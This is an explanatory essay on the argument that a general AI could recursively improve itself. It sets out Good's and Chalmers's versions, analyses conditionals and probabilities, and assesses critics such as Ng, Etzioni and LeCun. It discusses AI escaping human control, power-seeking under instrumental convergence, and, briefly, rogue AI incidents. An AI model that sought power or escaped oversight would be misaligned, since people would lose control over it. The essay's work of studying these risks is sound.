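# Do critics of AI risk answer the argument that a general AI could improve itself?

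## The argument that a general AI could improve itself

A general AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. One of the oldest arguments for worrying about such a machine is that building AI is itself an intellectual task. A general AI could therefore do AI research, the systems it built could do that research better, and after enough rounds people might face machines they cannot control. The process in which AI helps build successively better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

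Discussion of the argument often stalls early. One side says that if we build a general AI, it could build better ones, and the other replies that we are nowhere near building one. It is unclear whether this reply answers the argument. The argument is conditional, meaning that its central claim is about what could follow if a general AI were built. That claim can be true even if no one ever builds one, so expecting general AI later does not obviously weaken it. What would count as an answer depends on the argument's steps and on which of them involve a date.

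### Good's version

The statistician I. J. Good described this idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that engineers might first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to build one with that of a human baby, and then only a little more to build one with that of a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected this to lead to "explosive" scientific progress, meaning progress far faster than any before it, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, though he thought it probably didn't.

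The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

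Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, including machine design, so the machine's superiority as a designer follows without any evidence about real machines. But this establishes only that the machine could produce one superior design, and an explosion requires each later machine to design a better one by a worthwhile margin. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, without giving the further premise a reader might want. He also began with a machine already far beyond any human, which leaves open how people would build one.

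### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), tried to fill both gaps. "Singularity" is an older name for the intelligence explosion, and Chalmers set the argument out in numbered premises so that opponents could see what they had to deny. He distinguished three levels of machine. "AI" in his notation is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and Chalmers also calls it superintelligence. (The usual sense of that word is close to his: an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.) In slightly shortened form, the argument runs:

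1. AI will exist (before long, absent defeaters).
2. Given AI, AI+ will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. Given AI+, AI++ will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Therefore AI++ will exist (before too long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so "before too long" also means within centuries, with perhaps an extra century allowed. He chose these values to be conservative. Earlier advocates had made much bolder predictions. By his account, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. A critic who thought general AI was thirty years away would have agreed with Chalmers, who said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would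 surprise him, though he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war might wreck the industry, or people might decide against the research and stop it. Good had already noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. Chalmers's term doesn't cover everything that could prevent superintelligence, because the argument's conclusion would then be nearly empty. A hard limit on how intelligent a machine can be is not a defeater, since it would mean that the systems lacked the capacity in the first place. Chalmers concedes that the distinction is unclear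 for shortages of resources, which could count either as unfavourable circumstances or as a missing capacity.

He offers two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it too. The second is that the brain appears to be a machine, which engineers could eventually copy in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

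The second premise depends on an extendible method, a way of making AI that its makers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible, since a more faithful copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. *Introduction* (Awret 2012), which presents the commentaries on Chalmers's paper, reports that the computer scientist Drew McDermott denied that the methods on Chalmers's list are extendible. At this stage people make the improvements, because Chalmers's "AI" need only match an average human, who cannot do AI research. In his version, machines take over the design work only once they have passed the best human minds.

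The third premise expresses Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers uses δ for the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ system and its creator. He then assumes that any system that exceeds its creator by at least δ can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. By mathematical induction, the sequence continues and reaches AI++ after enough steps. The assumption rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack.

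Whether self-improvement leads to superintelligence depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Chalmers illustrates superintelligence as 100 times human intelligence on some reasonable scale. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough to reach that level. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent gain yields only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even an endless series of these improvements adds up to only about 21 per cent, so the machines keep improving but never become superintelligent. Igor Aleksander, another of the commentators in Awret's account, expected diminishing returns of this kind, but whether real AI research shows them is an empirical question.

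The induction also doesn't establish how long each better machine takes to build. Chalmers gets "soon after" from an extra premise, that such machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain. He distinguishes this from what he calls a speed explosion, in which faster processors make for faster designers of processors. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers says that physics rules out the infinity, but a process that stopped well short of it could still far outpace human thought.

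Chalmers adds that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It works for any ability, such as programming, if systems with more of that ability can build systems with still more of it, and if the abilities people care about increase along with it. In principle, a system well below human level overall could also start the process, if it could design a system better than itself. In 2010 he thought it unclear whether such systems would exist. The possibility matters more now that companies are trying to build an automated AI researcher, an AI that can do the work of a human AI researcher whether or not it can do everything else humans do.

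### Self-improvement and explosion

Good and Chalmers both moved quickly from self-improvement to an intelligence explosion, but current writers separate the two. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. Self-improvement without acceleration is a weaker condition that AI development arguably already meets. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) holds that some form of recursive self-improvement is already under way, since AI companies report that their own systems speed up their research. It uses "explosion" only for self-improvement strong enough that progress would accelerate even if computing power and the number of human researchers stayed constant.

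Specialists do not always mean the same thing by recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a working group at an AI safety event that October, which was asked to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. The members soon found that they had to settle whether the term still applies if humans carry out some of the steps, or if the AI does all the work and humans only supply hardware and approve its proposals. Conitzer thinks that the first case already describes the present. He also allows that RSI, once started, might fizzle out, leaving AI somewhat better but no different in kind. Someone who says that RSI has begun may therefore be claiming much less than Good did.

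Good imagined one machine designing a better one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a workforce of AI systems that adds to the effective number of researchers. Those researchers produce better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. The paper concentrates on software, because a company can put an improved program back to work almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years. The resulting explosion would compress years of advances into months or less. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Chan, Winter and colleagues treat it as a possibility that the evidence so far supports only in part. They list several things that could slow it, including diminishing returns and limits on computing power.

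### The step to danger

The argument needs another premise to get from superintelligence to risk, because neither Good nor Chalmers mentions danger in his conclusion. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He did attach a condition to his famous sentence about the last invention, though, which is that the machine must be "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes the condition, but Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. Chalmers lists both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among the possible results of an intelligence explosion.

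Defenders of the argument have given several reasons why a self-improving AI might be dangerous. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation devoted to the subject, held that the danger comes from indifference, because an AI might want the scarce resources humans need to survive for something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this idea in his instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as resources and power. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critic's reconstruction of Bostrom's case, attributes the threat to the combination of the machine's predictable, rapid rise and its unpredictable goals, which are probably at odds with ours. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that the argument needs a strong version of the thesis and contends that the leading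 defences do not establish it.

Chan and colleagues describe other dangers that do not depend on the machine's goals. Change could come faster than societies can adapt, and a government or company that controlled the most capable systems could escape the checks on its power. A reader could therefore reject all of Bostrom's claims about machine goals and still think superintelligence is dangerous.

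### The five premises

Put together, the argument for risk has five premises:

1. People will build a general AI.
2. A general AI could do AI research.
3. Its research would make AI better at a compounding rate.
4. Compounding improvement would produce superintelligence.
5. Superintelligence would put humanity at serious risk.

"Compounding" in premise 3 means that the gains from one round increase the gains from the next. It takes the place of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Premise 4 is separate because improvement might compound for a while and then reach a limit. Premise 5 is about serious risk, which is a weaker claim than certain catastrophe. Chalmers's proviso about defeaters also applies, since a war or a ban could interrupt the sequence at almost any point.

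Premises 2 to 5 form the conditional core, which implies that if people build a general AI, then, absent defeaters, humanity will be at serious risk. The core includes no date. A date would naturally belong in premise 1, the only premise that asserts that people will build a general AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith likewise observes that the main steps of his own argument do not require the relevant systems to arrive within any particular period, although timing can matter for other questions.

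Vinge, Kurzweil, Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky all took up Good's idea of an explosion. Those who press the concern in 2026 include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, who signed the paper by Chan and colleagues alongside researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Among critics, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield doubts premise 1 because, in her view, the brain does not compute. The AI researcher Toby Walsh disputes premise 3 in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). As Yampolskiy (2017) points out in *The Singularity May Be Near*, Walsh argues only that AI may reach superhuman intelligence without runaway growth, not that it will fall short of that level.

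## What counts as an answer to a conditional argument

The argument for risk has a conditional at its core: if people build a general AI (A, the antecedent), then people lose control of AI, with catastrophic results (B, the consequent). A critic who doubts A needs to know what follows about B.

### Denying the antecedent

People often accept a conditional while expecting its antecedent to stay false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) includes the warning "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock". Even if the listener leaves the wire alone, on the most natural reading the warning was right if the wire was live and wrong if it was dead. Similarly, whether a general AI would put humanity at risk depends on what it could do and how well people could control it. Showing that no one will build it does not address either question.

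Denying the antecedent is the fallacy of reasoning like this:

1. If A, then B.
2. Not A.
3. Therefore, not B.

The form is invalid because B can be true without A. Every square has four sides, but so do many other shapes. Likewise, people could lose control of AI without building a general one, for example if a narrower AI that does AI research started the self-improvement instead.

Few critics write the fallacy out in full. Someone who replies that general AI is far away (the distance reply) usually means that there is no reason to act now, and that is the fairer reading. But this conclusion differs from "not B" and needs its own premise. The critic might hold that work done today would be useless by the time general AI arrives, or that clear signs will appear early enough for people to prepare. Either premise could be true, but both are claims about preparation, and an estimate of when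 general AI will arrive doesn't establish them. If a critic supplies such a premise, defenders need to address it, because pointing out the fallacy doesn't answer it.

### Three readings of "if"

Philosophers disagree about what "if" means, and the rival accounts differ over what someone who doubts A should think of "if A, then B".

On the material reading, which the logician Gottlob Frege built into modern logic, the conditional is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. It means the same as "either not A, or B". Oddly, this means that a critic who is sure no one will ever build a general AI has to accept the conditional, because it is true whenever A is false. To reject it, the critic would have to hold that people will build a general AI and that no disaster will follow.

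Defenders gain nothing from this, because the same critic would also have to accept that if people build a general AI, it will cure every disease and harm no one. On the material reading, any conditional with an unlikely antecedent is itself likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a speaker who is 90 per cent certain that Sue won't be offered a job, and who thinks it only 10 per cent likely that she would decline an offer. On the material reading, "If they offer her the job, she will decline" is then 91 per cent likely, although the speaker plainly doesn't believe it. The same calculation applies to someone who is 90 per cent certain that no one will build a general AI, and who sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster if one is built. The 91 per cent doesn't show that this person agrees with the defender.

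Robert Stalnaker offered a stronger reading in 1968. He meant it to cover both indicative conditionals, such as "if it rains, they will cancel the match", and counterfactual ones, such as "if it had rained, they would have cancelled it". Either kind is true if B is true in the possible situation where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. A false antecedent no longer makes the conditional true automatically, so this reading suits the warning about the wire.

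Stalnaker's reading is problematic when A could come true in several ways. Suppose someone is about to pick one of a hundred straws, of which ninety are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. The natural probability that if the straw is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm is 10 per cent, because only one of the ten longer straws is under 15 cm. But the situation most like picking a 10 cm straw is picking the 11 cm one, so Stalnaker's test appears to count the conditional as true for all ninety 10 cm straws as well as the 11 cm one, which gives 91 per cent. General AI could also come about in several ways, for example by extending today's machine learning or by copying a human brain. An answer based only on the way that requires the smallest change from the present would ignore the others.

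The probabilistic reading takes them all into account. Adams (1965), in *Logic of Conditionals*, proposed that a person's confidence in "if A, then B" should equal the conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A). This is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than zero.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, he said that two people arguing about whether q will happen if p does are adding p hypothetically to what they believe and then arguing about q. He added that for someone certain that p is false, the question loses its meaning, except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. A critic who thinks general AI is impossible can therefore reasonably decline to estimate P(B|A). But if a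 critic thinks it is merely distant, they give A some probability, so it is fair to ask them what would happen next.

Edgington (1986) went further and argued that conditionals have no truth conditions, so "if A, then B" can be more or less credible without being true or false. That dispute continues, but it makes little difference here, because on either Stalnaker's reading or the probabilistic one, a person can think A unlikely and still accept or reject the conditional on its merits. The probabilistic reading also clarifies the term "serious risk". Saying that a general AI would put humanity at serious risk means that P(B|A) is too high to ignore.

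### The probability bound

Disaster can happen with general AI or without it, so its total probability has two parts:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

Since the second part can't be negative, it follows that

P(B) ≥ P(A) × P(B|A).

Suppose, for illustration, that P(B|A) is 0.2. If P(A) is 0.5, the probability of disaster is at least 0.10. A critic who persuades everyone that P(A) is only 0.1 lowers this bound to 0.02. This matters, because a less likely danger may deserve less money and attention. But P(B|A) is still 0.2, so if people did build a general AI, they would face the same chance of disaster as before.

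The bound is also only a minimum. If disaster had a probability of 0.05 even without general AI, perhaps because of narrower systems, then cutting P(A) from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the total risk from 0.125 to 0.065, and most of the remaining risk would come from futures without general AI. A critic who treats 0.02 as the whole risk assumes that those futures are safe, which is a numerical form of the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

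P(B|A) stays the same only if the critic's reason for doubting A has no bearing on B. Some reasons bear on both, as when a critic thinks that general AI is far off because it requires a deep theory of intelligence, and that people who had such a theory would know how to control what they built. That would lower both P(A) and P(B|A). The critic should then state the second claim explicitly, because it is an objection to the step from superintelligence to danger and needs its own evidence.

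### When chained conditionals fail

Chalmers's argument runs from AI to AI+ (more intelligent than any human) and from AI+ to AI++ (superintelligence). It seems obvious that if the first leads to the second and the second to the third, then the first leads to the third. Adams showed that this pattern can fail, using an election between Smith and Brown:

1. If Brown wins the election, Smith will retire to private life.
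2. If Smith dies before the election, Brown will win it.
3. Therefore, if Smith dies before the election, he will retire to private life.

A reasonable person could believe that Smith will retire if Brown wins the election, and that Brown will win if Smith dies before it. But the conclusion that Smith will retire if he dies before the election is absurd. In a hypothetical case, Smith has a 1 per cent chance of dying before the election. Brown is certain to win if Smith dies and has an even chance otherwise, so Smith is dead in only about 2 per cent of the cases in which Brown wins. If a living Smith would certainly retire after losing, the first premise is about 98 per cent likely and the second is certain, yet the conclusion has no chance of being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares such cases to saying that all kiwis are birds and almost all birds fly, even though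 no kiwi flies.

Adams concluded that ordinary logic is safe to use except where learning that the conclusion's antecedent is true would force the reasoner to withdraw one of the premises. For example, anyone who learned that Smith had died would stop believing the premise that he would retire if Brown won.

A defender of Chalmers's chain therefore has to support P(AI++ | AI and AI+), not just P(AI++ | AI+). On Chalmers's own definitions the two are equal, because anything more intelligent than every human is also at least as intelligent as an average one. AI+ therefore can't exist without AI, whereas Brown can win without Smith dying. The two probabilities can differ if a defender uses "AI" more narrowly. Chalmers counts people with brain implants as AI+ if they are intelligent enough. If "AI" means a stand-alone machine, an estimate of P(AI++ | AI+) that partly reflects such people may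 be higher or lower than P(AI++ | AI and AI+).

The full argument for risk is more vulnerable, because its last premise covers superintelligence however it arises. People might reach superintelligence after a century of slow work, testing every system before building the next, or automated research might reach it within months. Readers who picture the slow route may think superintelligence fairly safe, while those who picture the fast one may find it terrifying. The argument needs the probability of disaster given superintelligence that arose from a general AI through compounding self-improvement. Using that probability could strengthen or weaken the case for risk.

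There is a standard repair, which carries the earlier steps forward: if A, then B; if A and B, then C; so if A, then C. Simonelli, in *Considering the Exceptions*, notes that existing accounts of indicative conditionals treat this form as valid, and offers counterexamples to it. His challenge matters for theories of what "if" means. It doesn't affect the corresponding rule for probabilities, which follows from the definition of conditional probability:

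P(C|A) ≥ P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

If both factors on the right are 0.9, P(C|A) is at least 0.81. Longer chains add more factors, and there is a separate dispute about whether it makes sense to multiply many of them together.

### Five kinds of reply

Chalmers asks people who reject the argument for an intelligence explosion to say where they think it fails. He sorts the possible failures into structural obstacles, which stop self-improvement from compounding, correlation obstacles, which stop it from spreading to the abilities people care about, and defeaters. A critic can also dispute whether general AI will arrive, or accept the whole argument but deny that it should change what anyone does. Each of these five kinds of reply would, if successful, establish something quite different.

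The claim that people will never build a general AI, if true, rules out this route to disaster, though there may be others. The claim that general AI will come later does less, because it only lowers the probability of general AI before some date. Aleksander, in one of the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article, argued that existing AI shows human-level AI to be far off. Chalmers replied in 2012 that this may cast doubt on human-level AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but casts little doubt on his premise, which allows centuries. Aleksander's point could still be a strong objection to a defender who predicts general AI within five years.

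Denying a later premise lowers P(B|A), and so weakens the argument no matter when general AI arrives. But the critic has to dispute the premise as stated. McDermott objected that if each gain in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a minimum gain at every step, which rules out such a series. His reply is correct about the argument's form, but stipulating a minimum gain doesn't show that real machines would achieve one. Chalmers agrees that the premise is open to question, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis behind it.

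A teacher at a discussion in Berkeley put a parody to Chalmers that makes the same premise easier to see. A "superteacher" is a teacher who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. It is unclear whether anyone could train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make Good's conclusion credible. Defenders have to show that designing AI differs from teaching in the relevant way. Chalmers thinks they can argue this, but says the analogy is worth thinking about.

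Other critics object that a key word, most obviously "intelligence", changes its meaning between premises. It may mean skill at programming when the argument describes machines improving themselves, and skill at almost everything when it describes superintelligence. Machines might then become vastly better programmers without becoming any better at winning wars or solving social problems. If this objection succeeds, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, even if each premise is true in its own sense of the word. The conclusion could still be true, and a defender could repair the argument by adding a premise that connects the two abilities. Chalmers suggests that a brilliant designer of machines doesn't need the other abilities itself if it can build machines that have them. He accepts that it is an open question how closely such abilities go together.

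A critic who names a defeater accepts that the machines would have the capacity but expects something to prevent them from using it. This lowers P(B|A), because in some futures with general AI the process would stop early. It doesn't refute the version with "absent defeaters", which already allows for that possibility. A nuclear war might prevent superintelligence, but it would itself be a disaster. A ban would be better, but governments may have to take the argument seriously before they impose one. Chalmers thought that the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to continue. But when he raised the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, their consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first. One conversation is weak evidence about government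 policy, but it gives critics a reason not to assume that someone will stop the process.

In the remaining kind of reply, the critic accepts the conclusion or sets it aside, and denies that it should affect what people do. McDermott thought that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important topics, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of society's dependence on the internet. If they are right, people should rank the danger below those problems, but the danger is no smaller. Chalmers pointed out that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He wrote that even a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it now, though he allowed that their thinking might achieve nothing. To defeat his proposal, a critic would have to show that a hundred people are too many.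 That is hard to show by pointing to larger problems, because thousands or millions of people already work on those.

Chalmers counted seven of the 26 commentaries as wholeheartedly sceptical, and judged that only three of those engaged with his arguments in detail. His count warrants some caution because he was assessing replies to his own work.

### What defenders owe

The phrase "absent defeaters" can make an argument too hard to refute. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his argument in New York and criticised it in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). By Pigliucci's account, when asked what a defeater was, Chalmers said it was pretty much any obstacle that humans or nature could put in the way of AI development. Pigliucci objected that unless defeaters are classified and analysed, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless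 something proves X not to be true)".

The objection succeeds against the definition of defeaters that Pigliucci reports, but Chalmers uses a narrower one in his article, which excludes hard limits on intelligence. Such a limit would therefore make his conclusion false, so the conclusion isn't empty. Chalmers also classifies defeaters, but he doesn't estimate their probability and says only that it is far from obvious that there will be any.

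Prinz addresses that omission in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012). He accepts that the qualified claim has content but observes that the chance of superintelligence depends on the chance of a defeater, and he thinks a defeater is likely. He borrows Bostrom's simulation argument, which concerns the possibility that we live in a computer simulation, and reasons that superintelligent creators would probably destroy us before we could build a rival to them. He adds that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might kill us first. Chalmers replied in 2012 that superintelligent beings would probably run most of their simulations unobserved, millions at a time, and so would have little to fear from those inside. About the other causes he wrote "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

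This reply defends the conditional but does not support the forecast. Suppose that superintelligence would follow general AI with probability 0.9 if nothing interfered. If the chance that nothing interferes is also 0.9, the probability of superintelligence given general AI is at least 0.81. If that chance is only 0.1, the minimum falls to 0.09. Chalmers's argument supports the first probability, but a reader needs both to judge how worried to be.

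The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak for a different reason. He argued that existing sources of growth in intelligence, including cultural development and the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade, would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the time limit. Three centuries of the Flynn effect would add 90 points, which is enough for AI+ levels of intelligence but nowhere near AI++. The answer is reasonable, but it means that Chalmers's conclusion is interesting partly because of its time limit. A defender who relies on "soon after" in the later steps therefore can't dismiss every question about timing as irrelevant.

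Finally, a conditional doesn't help anyone decide what to do unless it comes with a probability. "If this plane crashes, the passengers will die" is a sound prediction on many flights, but very few people stay home because of it, since they know crashes are rare. A defender of the argument who wants funding or laws has to say roughly how likely general AI is and how likely disaster would be if people built it. The word "could" makes this easy to overlook because it covers even very unlikely events. A critic can agree that a general AI could improve itself and escape control, and still think the chance is one in a million.

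### Four questions for any reply

These distinctions give four questions to ask of any reply to the argument:

1. **Which premise does it dispute?** A reply may dispute one of the five premises, the links between them, or only the step from the conclusion to action.
2. **Does it give evidence against that premise?** Showing that a defender has not proved a premise is useful, but it leaves the premise's probability somewhere between nought and one.
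3. **Would the risk remain if the reply were right?** General AI might still arrive later, or a narrower system might do the same damage.
4. **What would it change about what to do?** A good reason to expect general AI in fifty years instead of five might justify slower and more basic research on safety, whereas a good reason to expect no compounding might justify moving the money elsewhere.

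## The reply that general AI is far away

Many critics of AI risk have answered the argument by saying that general AI is a long way off. On its own, this reply only disputes when people will build it. Most of the reply's well-known proponents have said more, and some also dispute what would happen afterwards.

### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the reply its best-known form in February 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Colonists on Mars may be dying of pollution in a few hundred years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but said he didn't know how to work productively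 on anything so distant.

Ng used the comparison for years. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated it at a conference in San Francisco and admitted that intelligent robots might be possible some day. Ng's own written version, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, adds that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet".

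Ng didn't deny that a general AI, if built, could improve itself. He allowed that advanced AI might eventually be dangerous, and his conclusion was about what to work on now. That conclusion also needs the premise that early work would be unproductive, which Ng supported only by saying that he didn't know how to do such work. He gave more evidence that general AI is far away. Translation systems in 2015 had processed more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that human learning works very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He may have been right about human learning, but a machine doesn't have to learn as people do to do AI research.

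It is also unclear which event Ng thought was centuries away. He usually spoke of evil or sentient machines. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that there is no clear path to sentient AI, which might take hundreds or thousands of years if it happens at all. A machine that improved AI without any inner experience would still satisfy the premises of the argument for risk, so an estimate for sentient AI provides little evidence about those premises.

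The comparison with Mars also assumes that AI risk has to wait for earlier events, which is part of what Ng needed to show. A commenter in the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) pointed out that work on Martian overpopulation would be absurd until several other things had happened. Overpopulation also builds up slowly and visibly, so colonists would have decades of warning. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell instead compared AI companies to people who are already moving the human race to Mars without having considered what anyone will breathe there.

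### Brooks and Etzioni

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI arriving in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing progress on narrow problems with progress towards a machine with a will of its own. This is mainly a claim about how far away such a machine is, and it leaves open what the machine would do if someone built it.

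Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to measure expert opinion about the distance. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the wording. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41 per cent:

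| Share of replies | When superintelligence would arrive |
|---|---|
| None | Within a decade |
| 7.5% | Between 10 and 25 years away |
| 67.5% | Over 25 years away |
| 25% | Never |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline that said experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. The survey can't support that headline because he didn't ask about threats. His argument depends on treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so as no threat. The most popular answer also covers everything from 26 years to many centuries, and the two extremes call for very different responses.

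Etzioni did dispute the step from superintelligence to danger elsewhere. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his objection that the popular dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy". If a highly intelligent machine need not act on its own initiative, superintelligence might be safe whenever it arrived. This objection would still stand even if his survey were badly wrong about dates.

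### Dafoe and Russell's answer

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni within weeks in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly argued that he had answered a claim Bostrom never made. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* states that its argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near or on anyone's ability to predict one. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was surprised to find his answer counted as evidence that he saw no threat. Bostrom had written that the expert surveys he cited gave too little probability to late dates.

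Dafoe and Russell observed that the same figures could have supported a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They also pointed to a survey of the most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad on balance or extremely bad for humanity. Those answers are better evidence of how much risk researchers see than answers about dates, although "bad on balance" covers outcomes far milder than extinction.

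They compared Etzioni's reasoning with ignoring climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would propose waiting until the forty-ninth year to start work on deflecting it. The analogy shows that distance in time is a poor reason, by itself, for delay. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and everyone agrees on what an impact would do. Nobody can calculate when general AI will arrive, and people disagree about what it would do, so the analogy can't show that AI deserves as much effort as an asteroid would.

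Dafoe and Russell also warned against confidence that a technology will never arrive. They cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. The case is striking, but they picked it because the expert was wrong. A critic could answer with fusion power, which has stayed decades away for much longer than its supporters expected.

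In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and defended his own survey as unique data. He did not address the objection that a risk more than 25 years away might still need work now.

### LeCun from distance to denial

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta, has changed his position more than the others. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* paraphrases his early view that human-level AI was not near, that it would raise important issues when it was, and that people should talk about them but not yet act. He did not dispute, and may even have partly accepted, the claim that a general AI could improve itself if it were built.

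In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun about his new company, AMI Labs, and about recent incidents involving rogue AI systems. Two weeks earlier, at Sciences Po in Paris, he had called large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots, very limited and "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He favours systems that build an internal model of the physical world and predict how it will change.

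LeCun doubts that LLMs will lead to general AI, but he is working on another route. If he is right about world models and his company succeeds, his own method will produce the general AI that the argument assumes. His Paris remarks are therefore a reason to expect general AI later, or from a different laboratory, but they aren't evidence about what it would do.

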